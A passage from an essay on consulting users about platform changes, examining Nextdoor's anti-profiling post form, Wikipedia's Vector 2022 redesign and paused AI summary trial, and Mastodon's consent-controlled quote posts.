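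This is a better design than a simple before-and-after count, and hiding the versions from the raters was sensible. But the measure is partly circular, because Nextdoor defined profiling as a description with too little detail or behaviour that was not criminal enough, and the form requires detail. Someone with a baseless suspicion can mention jeans and white trainers, and the post will look better to a rater although the suspicion is the same. The second half of the definition partly addresses this. Tolia said that a detailed description of a Hispanic man "walking around looking suspicious" would still count as profiling.

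Choosing the best of six versions also tends to exaggerate that version's effect, because its result is usually partly due to chance. Nextdoor's release statement doesn't give the number of posts or a margin of error, so readers can't judge the size of the exaggeration. A warning about "sketchy" men that never mentioned race would probably not have reached the raters.

The other figure is a 50% rise in abandoned posts, which users start but do not publish. The effect on published posts depends on the earlier abandonment rate, which the company did not give. If the rate was 20%, it would rise to 30%, and published posts would fall from 80 to 70 for every 100 started, or by 12.5%. If it was 40%, they would fall from 60 to 40, or by a third. Nextdoor assumed that many of the abandoned posts would have been offensive, but some users may have given up only because the form was tedious.

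Nobody outside Nextdoor seems to have checked the 75% figure, although some of the raters were outsiders. Eberhardt attributes her own figure, "more than 75 percent", to Nextdoor's tracking. In 2020 the company described the result as a 75% fall in racial profiling "reports", which is a different measure if "reports" means complaints from users. An outside study, *Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor* (2023), collected 2.6 million posts and found that richer neighbourhoods posted more about crime, but it did not test the form.

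Even the size of the original problem is uncertain. In The Daily Dot's *Nextdoor has a racism problem*, Tolia said that fewer than one post in 10,000 contained profiling and that a fifth of all posts were in Crime and Safety. Even if every profiling post was in that section, they made up fewer than one in 2,000 posts there. Reginald Pates, a Black resident of Berkeley, estimated in East Bay Express' *Letters for the week of October 7-13* that at least 20% of the messages on Nextdoor were alerts about "suspicious" people of colour. His figure was an impression, and he may have defined profiling more broadly. But a national average would look low even if profiling was common in a few neighbourhoods, and one post reaches everyone in the neighbourhood.

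### Objections from engineers and residents

Some Nextdoor engineers wanted the form to suggest a better description without requiring one. They pointed out that other social networks did not change their products when people complained about bullying or hate speech. Tolia answered that quality mattered more than quantity, and he accepted that fewer posts would cost the company some business. Eberhardt later wrote that the extra steps had not caused the large loss of users that industry observers had predicted.

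Some residents had a different concern and wrote to Campbell Washington to ask why the city would support a limit on expression, especially for people trying to keep their neighbourhoods safe. Hugh Bartlett, a volunteer moderator in Oakland, told The New York Times that members might feel picked on even when they reported things properly (*Website Meant to Connect Neighbors Hears Complaints of Racial Profiling*, 2016).

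The Oakland police supported the form. Lieutenant Chris Bolton said he would much rather know that a robber wore tennis shoes with red laces than know only the person's sex and race. He also worried that calls based on assumptions would waste officers' time and alienate residents. This is a good answer to the claim that the form makes neighbourhoods less safe, at least when the witness saw something distinctive. It is weaker when the witness saw a real burglar from behind in the dark, and it doesn't address the objection about expression. The form restricts what people can post, and its supporters thought the harm to their neighbours justified that.

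### After the release

Neighbors for Racial Justice was unhappy with how the process ended. In the spring Porter had called the form a step in the right direction, though still a test. By August Nextdoor had not met with the group since the test began in April, which the company confirmed. Porter still saw profiling in her neighbourhood, while Nextdoor said it knew of only two cases that had got past its software in recent months. Audrey Williams, another founding member, told BuzzFeed News that the group had done the work of consultants for free and that it had begun to feel like exploitation. Porter did not want the group's name on a product it had never had a chance to approve.

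The release was also incomplete. In October 2016, *Our Work Against Racial Profiling* (Tolia, 2016) listed the posting process in the phone apps, urgent alerts and replies to posts as things still to improve. Some Android users didn't get the new process until May 2017.

Some people who were discussed on Nextdoor had no part in the campaign's success. East Bay Express' *Access Denied* describes Mike Zint, a homeless activist in Berkeley whom Nextdoor members accused of theft and drug use. Zint joined to reply, but Nextdoor closed his account because he had no home address it could verify. The company was considering accounts for people without an address, but these would not have let them read or join neighbourhood conversations. Ahlberg's guests were in a similar position because they did not live in the neighbourhood where people were discussing them. A platform that involves only its users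 will miss people like Zint and these guests.

In 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, complaints about Nextdoor increased again. Volunteer moderators were deleting posts about Black Lives Matter, and some Black users said they had left because neighbours kept reporting Black teenagers. Sarah Friar, by then the chief executive, took the blame for the deletions in an NPR interview, KPBS's *It's 'Our Fault'* (2020). She said the moderators had followed an outdated rule against national topics. Neighbors for Racial Justice had complained to the company five years earlier that some moderators removed posts calling out profiling, but the form did not address this problem.

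Friar also said that Nextdoor had no data on its users' race. It therefore could not tell whether Black members were leaving faster than others, before or after the form. According to Nextdoor (2023), the company began asking American users to volunteer this information in April 2023. The same log shows that, by July 2022, over 10,000 of the more than 35,000 moderators who had registered for the course on bias had completed it. KPBS had put the total number of moderators in the hundreds of thousands.

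Nextdoor's ties to the police also became an issue in 2020. In June the company removed a feature that let users forward their posts to the police. The New York Times' *Nextdoor Removes App's 'Forward to Police' Feature* dates the feature to 2016, the year of the form. In September the racial justice group Kairos announced a campaign against the remaining police partnerships in *Nextdoor users urge the company to cut ties with police* (2020), after Nextdoor's leaders had told the group they would keep them. Oakland had been able to use these partnerships to threaten the company in 2015.

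Nextdoor has kept the form. Its guide to crime posts, still online in January 2026, describes questions that ask about the activity first and require several details about any person. Nextdoor's later reminders are gentler. One from 2021 detects phrases such as "All Lives Matter" in a post and asks the writer to consider editing it, which is closer to what the engineers had wanted in 2016.

### How much was participation and how much was pressure

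Nextdoor probably acted because of outside pressure, and the group's involvement shaped much of what it built. Before the October meeting, Tolia had promised reminders, training and expert advice, none of which would have stopped anyone from posting. The form that Nextdoor tested six months later was much closer to Porter's. Between the meeting and the test, the council threatened to withdraw and Tolia overruled his staff's doubts.

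Tolia gave more weight to persuasion. He told BuzzFeed News that civic groups in Oakland, rather than bad press, had brought the problem to his attention, although he told Splinter that the March 2015 article had "floored" him. Both may be true, but the company made its public promises seven months after that article and about a week after the second article. The two causes are also hard to separate because the same activists supplied the design and lobbied the city. If they had only offered a design, they might have ended up like the non-profits in Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which sent in reports and waited. Nextdoor could perhaps have satisfied the city with the warning screen if the city had made its threat without a specific design to demand.

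Few marginalised communities have this kind of leverage. Nearly a third of Oakland households used Nextdoor by May 2016, the company's headquarters were across the bay, and the council controlled something the company wanted. The request was also easier to grant than the one Instagram faced, because it affected only one section of the site, while Instagram's critics were asking it to hold back the format it was counting on for growth.

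The group's influence did not last much longer than the dispute between the city and the company. The group had shaped the idea and the prototype, but Nextdoor alone decided what to release, so the group never got beyond consultation on Arnstein's ladder. By the time it complained of being left out, Campbell Washington was praising the result, and in October 2016 she presented Nextdoor with a city proclamation. While the threat still stood, the council could have asked the company to share the test results with the group and let the group approve the final form. Porter relied on a promise that they would revisit the form together if it turned out to have blind spots.

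## Wikipedia's 2023 redesign and 2025 AI summaries: resistance after long and short consultation

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have more leverage over their platform than the Oakland activists had over Nextdoor. They write the encyclopedia without pay, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site and develops its software, cannot do without them. As a group, they are not a marginalised community. But few platform updates have as full a public record of consultation and resistance as Wikipedia's, because editors argue on public pages in signed and dated comments, and the Foundation's developers keep most of their task lists public.

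The Foundation worked on a new page design for more than three years before releasing it on English Wikipedia in January 2023, and editors protested. They protested again in June 2025, when the Foundation gave them about a week's notice of a trial of AI-written article summaries.

### Three years of work on a new design

Vector 2022 is a skin, or layout, for all pages on Wikipedia's desktop site. It limits the width of the text, keeps the table of contents visible in a sidebar instead of inside the article, and moves many links into menus. Olga Vasileva, the Foundation's lead product manager, said in IT Brew's *Wikipedia’s 2022 redesign is the first in a decade* that the Foundation had concentrated on mobile readers since the previous design of 2010. The team changed the width because it found in its data that people read Wikipedia more slowly than other sites.

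The project began in 2019. Wikipedia's Vector 2022 information page lists interviews with several communities in 2020 and five rounds of feedback on prototypes between March 2020 and June 2022. The Foundation first launched the design in 2020 on Wikipedias smaller than the English one, including the French, Persian and Hebrew editions. Volunteer ambassadors handled the outreach in languages such as Persian and Vietnamese.

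By August 2022 the design was the default on half of the 20 largest wikis, according to EpicPupper and SGrabarczuk in *Vector (2022) deployment discussions happening now*, a report that Foundation staff helped write for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. People jumped between sections of an article 50% more often than with the old table of contents and started 30% more searches. Page views, new accounts and edits had not fallen. An editor replied below the report that the Foundation was testing the wrong things. For example, it had measured whether people used the header that stays on screen as they scroll, which does not show that they found their way around more easily. The objection is fair, since a menu that is always visible will get more clicks whether or not it helps.

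The trials also made it harder for English Wikipedia's editors to refuse the new design, because many other communities already had it and the Foundation wanted the same one everywhere.

Even so, the Foundation gave editors a real part in the decision. In July 2022, in a discussion now archived at Wikipedia's *Village pump (proposals)/Archive 192*, it asked how it should consult them and what it needed to fix before the release. The editors decided that it had to hold a request for comment (RfC), an open discussion in which editors argue for and against a proposal and volunteers, called closers, judge the result. Editors and staff drafted the question together, and the RfC ran that autumn.

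The information page describes the reactions as mixed. The closers of an RfC weigh the arguments as well as how many people took each side. Here they concluded that the Foundation could go ahead if it first gave all users, with or without an account, a way to change the page width. The editors therefore had an instrumental voice, because the Foundation had to change the design before releasing it.

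The Foundation barely met this condition in November 2022. It added a button that widened the text in browser windows at least 1,600 pixels wide, but people without an account had to click it again on every article.

### The release and the demand for a rollback

On 18 January 2023, Vector 2022 became the default skin on English Wikipedia. According to the Foundation's notice in *Archive 203* of Wikipedia's technical village pump, the change would apply to all desktop readers without an account, and to editors who were still using the old default and had not set it in their global settings. Editors who had already chosen another skin saw no difference. Anyone with an account could switch back.

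The next day, after many complaints, editors opened a second RfC to demand a rollback. It ran for eight weeks, until 16 March. Most participants wanted the old design back, but the closers found no consensus for that. They did find a rough consensus for making unlimited page width the default. Editors then asked for a review of the closers' judgement and held another discussion about the width.

The Foundation did not make the one change on which the closers of the second RfC had found agreement. Ten months later, the text was still narrow by default for readers without an account, as editors complained in a third RfC, *Requests for comment/Evaluation of Vector 2022* (2024). The closers had suggested trying again after six months with better data, perhaps from surveys. The editors who opened the third RfC asked what people liked and disliked about the design and what they would change, rather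 than proposing a rollback. Others could add a plus or a minus to each answer.

The answers show why it was hard to agree. Several editors liked the narrow text best because it made reading easier, while others said it wasted space. Some liked the table of contents in the sidebar, and some wanted it back in the article as well. One editor disliked the design at first but came to like it with use.

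Editors disagreed about whether the width button worked. One insisted that it now kept the reader's choice, and another could not find it. A third worked out that the button appeared only in windows wider than about 1,400 pixels, although the limit on text width took effect from about 1,100. People with windows between those sizes got narrower text without the button.

Vector 2022 is still the default on English Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation has extended it to other sites, including Finnish Wikipedia and Commons, the shared image library. In 2024 the Foundation added a menu that lets anyone, with or without an account, choose larger text, a wider page or a dark background. This gave readers much of what participants in the autumn 2022 RfC had asked for, more than a year after the redesign's release.

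### People the consultation missed

According to the information page, there were at least eleven consultations, seven of them before the release. Readers without an account had almost no part in the decision, although they had the most to lose from a bad one because they could not switch back permanently. To see the old design, they had to add text to the address of each page or install a browser extension that did so. From May 2022 the Foundation introduced the new design in banners, but it showed these only to logged-in users. Readers took part mainly as test subjects, and the Foundation planned to announce the change to them shortly before the release, which is "informing" on Arnstein's ladder.

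Some of this had a technical cause. A Foundation engineer told IT Brew that about 90% of page views by logged-out readers come from stored copies of pages. Everyone gets the same copy, which probably explains why it was difficult to keep a reader's choice from page to page. The Foundation worked on the problem from April to August 2023, after the release. By then editors elsewhere had raised it too. Objections listed on Chinese Wikipedia's Vector 2022 talk page (2023) included a "strong protest" that unregistered users had no choice of skin, and some editors petitioned to delay the change there.

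Many registered editors did not hear about the process either. In the 2024 RfC, one editor wrote that they would have strongly opposed the change if anyone had held an RfC about it, and another participant pointed out that there had been two. Much of the consultation took place on noticeboards called the village pumps. An editor in a later discussion said that only 1 in 500 registered editors ever posts there, and 1 in 6 experienced editors.

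Taking part was also a lot of work. The debate before the release grew to more than 90,000 words, about six hours of reading at 250 words a minute. People who had little free time or read English slowly could hardly follow it.

Readers with accessibility needs are harder to find in the record because the consultations did not treat them as a separate group. The Foundation's project on accessible reading, which led to the larger text and the dark background, started in July 2023, six months after the release. In the 2024 RfC, several editors complained that the design had too little contrast to separate the menus from the article. One of them could not use it without writing their own styling code and wondered why the fixed table of contents didn't make everyone else feel sick. The editor did not mention a disability, and people who found the narrow text easier may have had accessibility needs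 too. Most readers have neither the account nor the skill needed to fix a page with their own code.

### Did the consultation fail?

On one reading, the long consultation failed. If taking part makes people feel that an update is partly theirs, three years of prototypes and discussions should have earned the redesign a better reception than mixed reactions before release and a majority for rollback afterwards. The Foundation also weakened its own process by delivering only a limited version of the width button, and then by keeping the narrow text as the default after the editors who closed the discussion found rough consensus against it. People who had argued for months about page width could reasonably doubt that their agreement mattered.

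The numbers alone cannot prove this reading. Nobody knows how strong the backlash would have been without the consultation, and people who dislike a new design have more reason to join a discussion about removing it than people who don't mind it. The people who objected in January 2023 may also not have been the ones who tried the prototypes. Participants sign their comments, so a researcher could compare names to see whether people who had taken part earlier were less likely to demand a rollback.

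On the other reading, the consultation kept the dispute within a process that could settle it. Without it, the dispute might have escalated like an earlier one over Media Viewer, a new way of displaying images. In 2014 editors of German Wikipedia changed their site's code to hide the feature, and the Foundation responded with "superprotect", a lock that kept them from changing such code. English Wikipedia's editors could have tried something similar in 2023, but they opened an RfC and waited eight weeks for a result that most participants had not wanted. By 2024 they were discussing how to improve the design.

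The second reading seems more convincing for editors, though the process wasn't the only factor. Editors could return to the old skin with a few clicks, which gave them less reason to fight the change. Some of the anger may also have faded with time, as it often does after a redesign. Neither reading works well for readers without an account, because they had no say in the process and couldn't easily switch back.

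### AI summaries at a week's notice

The second update would have put a short summary, written by a language model, above an article's introduction. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments/Simple Article Summaries* explains that the summaries were proposed because many articles are long and use language well above the average adult's reading level. Volunteers had tried to write simpler versions by hand, as in Simple English Wikipedia, but only in a few languages.

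Editors who protested in June 2025 often assumed that the Foundation had consulted nobody. In fact it had been discussing and testing the idea for about ten months:

| When | What the Foundation did | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | It discussed machine-written content at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference. | Editors who attended the session |
| October 2024 | It tested a prototype with a summary of the article on dopamine. | Eight readers |
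| December 2024 | It offered summaries through a browser extension for two weeks. | People who had installed the extension |
| Spring 2025 | It compared reactions to good summaries, bad summaries and none. | A paid panel from outside Wikipedia |
| March 2025 | It posted a message on the technical village pump. | Editors who follow that page |
| From 3 June 2025 | It ran a survey about who should check the summaries. | A sample of logged-in editors |

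None of this gave English Wikipedia's editors a chance to decide whether they wanted summaries at all. The Wikimania session came closest, but it misled the Foundation because a few groups at an international conference were a poor guide to what the wider community would accept. Participants wanted editors to have some control, and most groups preferred to correct summaries after publication, since this meant less work beforehand. Ten months later, even an editor who sympathised with the project insisted that editors approve each summary before readers saw it.

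The eight people who tested the summary in October found it useful and had "a high level of trust" in it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments* describes the same result as "an appropriate level of trust". An editor later checked the five sentences of the dopamine summary that the Foundation had published as its example, and found that the article supported only one of them. For instance, the summary linked dopamine to a sense of pleasure, but the article says pharmacologists now think dopamine signals how much something is worth pursuing. If the eight readers saw this text, their trust in it was a reason for concern.

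In December, people opened the summary on 825 of 10,198 page views, or 8.1%. Of the 101 who answered a question about it, roughly three quarters found it useful. All of them had chosen to install an experimental extension, so they were probably keener on new features than the average reader.

The Foundation did see the risk of bad summaries. In its request for the panel study, *[FY25-WE.3.1.12] Simple summaries on Mobile and Desktop Web*, it asked how summaries of varying quality would affect Wikipedia's reputation and trust in it. Researchers randomly assigned people to see a good summary, a bad one or none, and asked about their trust in Wikipedia before and after. This was a sensible test of what would soon worry editors, but the researchers delivered their report internally, so editors could not use it when they argued about the same question in June.

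### The protest and the pause

Editors posted many objections on Wikipedia's *Village pump (technical)* page on 3 June. Many wrote little more than "no" or "yuck". Others pointed out that every article already begins with a summary, which editors have sometimes spent weeks negotiating, and that language models make things up. They feared damage to Wikipedia's reputation as a site written by people. Volunteer time was another common concern, since somebody would have to check the summaries and recheck them whenever an article changed.

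The survey made things worse. According to the task record in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Summaries* (2025), staff had been preparing it since March and planned to show it to 20% of logged-in editors. It started on the evening of 3 June, when the protest was already under way. It asked how editors should manage the summaries, and people who took it found almost no way to reject the idea. Some nearly gave the wrong answer because the answer scale was reversed on the last page. One editor urged people to fill it in hundreds of times to spoil the results, but another asked them not to.

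The dispute over the survey raised the question of whom the Foundation should listen to. One editor defended random samples, arguing that a link on a noticeboard attracts mainly the most active people. Another answered that the 85 or so participants in the discussion probably resembled the editors who would have to check the summaries. A random sample is better for learning what editors in general think, but a feature that depends on volunteers will not work if the likely volunteers refuse.

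Some editors threatened to leave, and others discussed using the site's own code to hide the summaries, a method German Wikipedia editors had used against another feature in 2014. On 4 June, little more than a day after the first objections, Vasileva announced that the Foundation would pause the launch. She admitted that it could have introduced the idea better in March.

The trial had not begun. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* describes an experiment that "showed users" summaries, but only the earlier tests had done so. heise online's *Wikipedia* more accurately describes the trial as still to come. The Wikimedia Foundation had scheduled it to start with 1% of mobile readers on Monday 9 June and expand to 10% two days later. The Foundation's settings for the banner inviting readers to take part still left the start date open, and the campaign was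 switched off.

In May, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) planned to involve editors late. Staff would install the summaries for testing, check the data collection and prepare the banner before announcing the experiment on Wikipedia. The Foundation had also settled its measures of success by then. It wanted more than 4% of readers to open a summary, with no harm to page views or the length of visits. None of these targets measured whether the summaries were accurate.

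Better information might have removed one objection. An editor argued that experimenting on readers without their consent was unethical and that an opt-in trial "might be a different story". The trial was opt-in, and during the December test the summary had also stayed closed until the reader clicked on it and was labelled as not verified by an editor. Many of the protesters don't seem to have known this. But better information would not have satisfied the many editors who wanted no machine-written text on Wikipedia under any conditions.

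### What changed afterwards

Vasileva promised that the Foundation would bring no summaries to Wikipedia without editors' involvement and would work out the next steps with them. The commitment to involve editors was not entirely new, because the Foundation had already written in 2024 that working with communities on moderation would be crucial. But editors could now discuss whether to have the feature before readers saw it. The survey was still running that night, and a Foundation manager hoped that staff and volunteers could review the results together.

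The joint work on this feature made little progress. In September 2025 a developer removed the experiment's code, noting in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Article Summaries* (2025) that work on it had halted. A spokesperson had said in June that the Foundation was still interested in AI summaries, according to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*. Editors were already drafting a general statement on AI. One editor proposed that the statement require the Foundation to inform them "early and often", so that they could object before it had put much work into a project.

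The quick pause in 2025 doesn't show that a short consultation serves people better than a long one, because the two cases differed in other ways. The Foundation could easily give up a two-week trial, whereas Vector 2022 was already running on more than 300 sites by January 2023. Opposition to the summaries was also nearly unanimous, while the community had been divided over the redesign. And the Foundation needed editors to check the summaries, which gave them more power over this update than they had over the redesign's page width.

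Earlier involvement could still have saved the Foundation most of ten months' work. During the protest, editors proposed other ways to make articles easier to read. Software could flag overly technical introductions for people to rewrite, or volunteers could write short summaries for the hardest articles. One editor asked the Foundation to start with the problem before deciding whether AI was the right tool. The Foundation could have heard all this in the summer of 2024 if it had raised the question at the village pump as well as at a conference.

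Readers who struggle with difficult text were again mostly absent, though they might have gained the most from a good summary. They include children, people reading in a second language and some people with learning disabilities. The Foundation does not mention recruiting them in its descriptions of its tests. A few editors argued on their behalf, and one warned that many readers might be happy with a feature that the core community hated. But when someone mentioned the claim that most American readers are comfortable only with text for ten-year-olds, another editor replied, "It's not our fault that most Americans are bad readers." The errors in the example gave editors good reason to reject these particular summaries. But like the printers in UTOPIA, the editors were the organised group, and their protest left less confident readers with the same articles as before.

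## Mastodon's quote posts: when marginalised users want opposite things

Wikipedia's editors were nearly unanimous about the AI summaries. Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, had a harder conflict over quote posts because marginalised users were on both sides. A quote post lets someone share another person's post with their own followers and add a comment. Some trans and queer users had come to Mastodon to escape abuse on Twitter and wanted it to remain without quote posts. Many Black users who arrived from Twitter in 2022 missed them. Mastodon refused to add quote posts in 2018, then released them in September 2025 with controls for the person being quoted.

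Mastodon is free software that runs on more than 7,000 separate servers, each with its own rules and moderators. The servers exchange posts with each other and with other software, in a network known as the fediverse. The organisation that develops the software, also called Mastodon, runs two servers, including the largest. Users of other servers get an update only when the people who run their server install it.

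### The case against quote posts

Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, ruled out quoting in a 2018 statement, which the textbook chapter *Design Example* reprints. He wrote that quoting inevitably makes people behave worse. They quote when they should reply, and so speak "at your audience instead of with the person you are talking to". Even quoting an awful comment to ridicule it, he argued, brings it more readers. Mastodon later gave harassment as the reason, saying that people on other platforms had used quotes to direct hate speech at someone or take a post out of context.

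*Social threat modeling and quote boosts on Mastodon* describes how such a pile-on works. An attacker finds a post and shows it to many people who are likely to be hostile, and some of them send the author abusive replies and messages. Quoting makes it easy to show the post to those people, and lets the attacker add a comment telling followers how to react. Twitter also once let people with private accounts quote a post so that their followers could see the quote but the post's author could not.

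The evidence that quoting increases abuse is weak. *Black Twitter, quoting, and white views of toxicity on Mastodon*, an essay by a queer Mastodon user, cites a 2016 study in which quote tweets contained fewer insults than replies. It also cites interviews with 32 Twitter users, which suggested that quotes can seem more aggressive when people use them to call someone out. These findings are compatible because a polite quote can still send hundreds of angry people to its target, and counting insults in the quotes would miss this.

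### What Black users missed

Mastodon grew from 300,000 monthly active users to nearly two million after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. In *The Whiteness of Mastodon*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Johnathan Flowers, a Black and disabled philosopher of technology, about the newcomers' experience. Flowers argued that Black Twitter, the large community of Black users there, had formed through quote tweets, retweets and hashtags. These features let people carry offline customs onto Twitter, such as call and response, in which a statement invites others to answer and add to it, and playing the dozens, a contest of joking insults. Disabled users relied on quotes to add their own experience to a conversation and pass information through their network.

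People also quoted posts to criticise them. When the FBI published a tribute to Martin Luther King, the author Marc Lamont Hill quoted it with the words "This you?" and a picture of the letter in which the FBI had urged King to kill himself. The contrast works because readers see the tribute and the letter together. Mekka Okereke, a Black Mastodon user, found conversations more pleasant on Mastodon than on Twitter but asked whether Black Lives Matter could have happened on Mastodon.

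Survey data suggests that Black and white Americans see such criticism differently. In PLOS Blogs' *Reflecting on Twitter, White Flight, & “Quote Tweet” Tensions at Mastodon*, the scientist Hilda Bastian cites a 2022 Pew survey about calling people out for potentially offensive posts. Among Black respondents, 71% said it holds people accountable and 26% said it punishes people who don't deserve it. Among white respondents, the figures were 44% and 51%. Bastian also mentions a former Twitter employee who said that quote tweets had not increased abuse, without explaining what counted as abuse. The definition matters because a rater who doesn't know the dozens, a Black American game of trading insults, could easily mistake it for harassment.

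Bastian also found a difference in behaviour. In a study of 800,000 American Twitter users in 2020, Black users wrote 9.1% of all tweets, 10.0% of quote tweets and only 7.5% of replies. White users wrote 83.7% of tweets and 86.6% of replies. Black users' preference for quoting was slight and the gap in replies was larger, but Rochko's advice to reply instead of quoting still suited white users' habits better.

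### Disagreement within the groups

Trans and queer people had driven many of Mastodon's early protections against abuse, so opponents of quoting often said the platform should defer to trans and queer users. The essay's author, who had used Mastodon since 2017, objected that they were far from unanimous. The author also criticised white people who cited white trans and queer users on the subject without mentioning Black ones.

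Not everyone who wanted quote posts thought them essential. A user called futurebird thought Mastodon could manage without them, but worried that the refusal had come to symbolise whose concerns mattered. Okereke did not mind whether Mastodon added them, and cared more about how people dismissed Black users in the debate. Many people also had reasons to support both sides. Women of colour, queer people and disabled people are frequent targets of harassment, and some of them use quotes to organise or to answer their harassers. They would have belonged in both groups if a workshop had divided participants into "harassment victims" and "people who quote".

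Okereke thought Mastodon's rules for replies were a much worse problem than quotes. He described a Black woman who joined in November 2022 and received racist threats from someone on a neo-Nazi server. The attacker's followers saw the replies and joined in. People on her own server could not see them and asked whether she was overreacting, and she went back to Twitter. If Mastodon had asked users only whether they wanted quotes, it would not have learned about this problem.

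### From refusal to release

In January 2023 Rochko wrote that he felt less strongly about quotes than he had in 2018 and that there was clearly a lot of demand for them. On 1 May he announced that Mastodon would add them. The work then took more than two years, partly because the fediverse had no agreed way for one server to request permission from another to quote a post.

NLnet, a foundation that distributes European Commission money, funded the research and development with a grant. NLnet's *ActivityPub Quote Posts* dates the project from February 2024 to January 2026 and gives its aim as a form of quoting that is harder to weaponise. In February 2025 Mastodon published its plan, promising that authors could choose whether others may quote them, would be notified of each quote, and could withdraw their post from it. Mastodon also said that the lack of quotes was keeping many people from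 joining the fediverse, so it wanted growth as well as a fairer platform.

Mastodon turned on quoting on its own two servers in September 2025. According to Fedi.Tips' *How do I quote posts in Mastodon?*, version 4.5 came out on 6 November and brought quoting to other servers.

### What Mastodon says about its consultation

In its plan, Mastodon said it had spent time over a couple of years with "community leaders across a spectrum of interests". It learned from them that many groups use quotes as their main way to build consensus and community. This is close to what Flowers had said in 2022, but the plan does not mention Black users.

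In *Pre-FEP*, a public forum thread about Mastodon's draft specification, one commenter raised the omission. They thought Mastodon had probably not consulted many Black and Brown people, and doubted that it could build the feature well when it seemed so reluctant. A Mastodon team member replied that the team had "absolutely" consulted those communities and learned a lot, but would not identify anyone without permission. The commenter accepted this and thanked the team.

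Mastodon gave no numbers and did not say how it chose the leaders, whether they disagreed, or whether any of them could have rejected a design. Protecting people's identities is a good reason to withhold names, particularly when they might face harassment for taking part, but it does not explain these other omissions. Without that information, the process counts at most as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Readers also cannot tell whether the leaders wanted authors to be able to withdraw from a quote, or whether Mastodon added this because of its own earlier fears.

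Other software developers had a traceable influence. Mastodon first drafted its own format for stating who may quote a post, then replaced it with one from GoToSocial, another fediverse project, and credited GoToSocial in the specification. But the team wanted the thread to stay technical and set aside questions about how the feature would look and feel to users. As a result, people who could read code could see the draft and change it, but everyone else had to trust that someone had spoken for them.

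### How the controls work

Mastodon's guide to quoting and its specification describe the following steps:

1. Before publishing, an author chooses who may quote the post: anyone, followers only, or nobody else. The default is anyone. Authors can change it for all future posts or for a single one. Nobody else can quote a followers-only post, and people whom the author has blocked cannot quote new posts.
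2. A user who wants to quote a post selects "Quote" in a menu. The user's server sends a request to the author's server, which normally answers at once according to the author's settings. If the answer is yes, it issues an approval stamp, a small digital record that other servers check before they display the quote.
3. The author receives a notification, unless their own filters block it.
4. An author who dislikes a quote can withdraw the post from it. This deletes the stamp. The quoter's comment stays online, but the quoted post disappears from it, and the author cannot undo this.

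Changing the settings or blocking someone affects only future quotes. Posts from before version 4.5 stay closed to quoting unless their authors open them one at a time. Readers can hide quote posts from their own timeline, but the people who run a server cannot turn quoting off for all its members. The members of a server set up as a refuge from harassment therefore cannot decide as a community to turn quoting off.

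Mastodon cannot enforce these rules on other software. A server that does not support the specification can quote a Mastodon post without permission, and the author gets no notice. Mastodon users would see only an ordinary post, because their servers display a quote of another person only if it has a valid stamp. A hostile server that does use stamps could also fail to pass on a withdrawal of permission, so other servers are supposed to recheck stamps periodically.

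### Whether the design meets both concerns

For people who fear harassment, the controls improve on what Twitter offered in 2018. They can opt out completely, and the request for approval makes secret quoting harder. But an author who keeps the default learns of a hostile quote only after it is public, when a pile-on may already have started, and has to remove the post from each quote separately. Someone who expects abuse can avoid this by turning quotes off in advance, but that also leaves them out of friendly exchanges.

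The default of "anyone" helps people who missed call and response, because most conversations can go ahead without people asking permission. Since September 2025, users have also been able to see a list of the quotes of another person's post, as Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, September 2025* (2025) notes. They couldn't follow a conversation from one quote to the next in this way when people used screenshots.

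The design is much less helpful for criticism of the powerful. On Mastodon, the FBI could have stopped anyone from quoting its tribute, or withdrawn the tribute from Hill's quote, leaving "This you?" with nothing to refer to. *Social threat modeling* raised this objection more than two years before the release, asking whether a politician who says something racist should be able to prevent people from quoting it. The author also feared that white users would demand consent mainly from people of colour. The Guardian (2023) had reported a precedent, in which Mastodon users demanded that Flowers hide his posts about race behind content warnings.

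A critic can still post a screenshot, which the quoted person cannot withdraw. But a harasser can do the same, and the target gets no notification. In the essay, making a screenshot with a link and a description for blind readers took seven steps, though a harasser who doesn't care about blind readers could stop after three. Even so, extra steps may put off people who harass on impulse, and *Social threat modeling* describes much harassment as impulsive. Reece (2025), in *An update on Mastodon quote posts*, warned that frequent withdrawals could push more people towards screenshots, though he thought the risk was small.

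*Social threat modeling* also suggested a rule based on audience size, under which nobody could quote a person with less than a tenth of their own followers. An account with 50,000 followers could not expose one with 2,000 to a crowd by quoting it, but the smaller account could still quote the larger one. This would protect criticism of the powerful better than consent does. But it would not stop a pile-on that many small accounts start together, and it would prevent a well-known activist from quoting a racist with few followers. None of Mastodon's three settings limits quoting by audience size.

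### Use and complaints since the release

There seem to be no published figures on how often people quote posts, withdraw quotes or report abusive ones, so nobody outside Mastodon can say whether harassment rose. According to Mastodon (2025), moderators' tools now show the quoted post alongside the reported one, which should make abuse easier to recognise.

Some complaints concern compatibility. A participant in the forum thread pointed out that Mastodon 4.5 treats every post without a stated quoting rule as closed to quoting. People on software where everyone quotes freely became unquotable on Mastodon without having asked for it. Other projects are adopting the specification, including Hackers' Pub, whose developer hongminhee announced support for choosing who may quote a post and for withdrawing that permission later.

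The best evidence about users comes from Mastodon's *Discovery Week 2026* (2026), a report on surveys and group discussions held that May. One respondent limited who could quote them for fear of losing their job over their opinions. Another complained that quotes brought back accounts they had filtered out. But the only problem that came up on all five days was the lack of control over replies. Of 31 people who commented on replies that only the replier's followers can see, nine described them as a route for abuse. Okereke had described this problem more than three years earlier. Mastodon now lists reply controls among the large projects it hopes to make progress on over the next few years.

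The report has little evidence on whether quote posts work for Black users. Of the 100 people who answered the question about ethnicity, 80 chose European and no more than three chose a Black, African or Afro-Caribbean identity. Mastodon acknowledges that Black users were "notably absent" and that LGBTQIA+ respondents gave lower scores for safety. Mastodon recruited in English, at short notice, and mostly reached people who already followed the fediverse closely, so people who had left because of racism were unlikely to hear about the survey.

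### Making the disagreement visible

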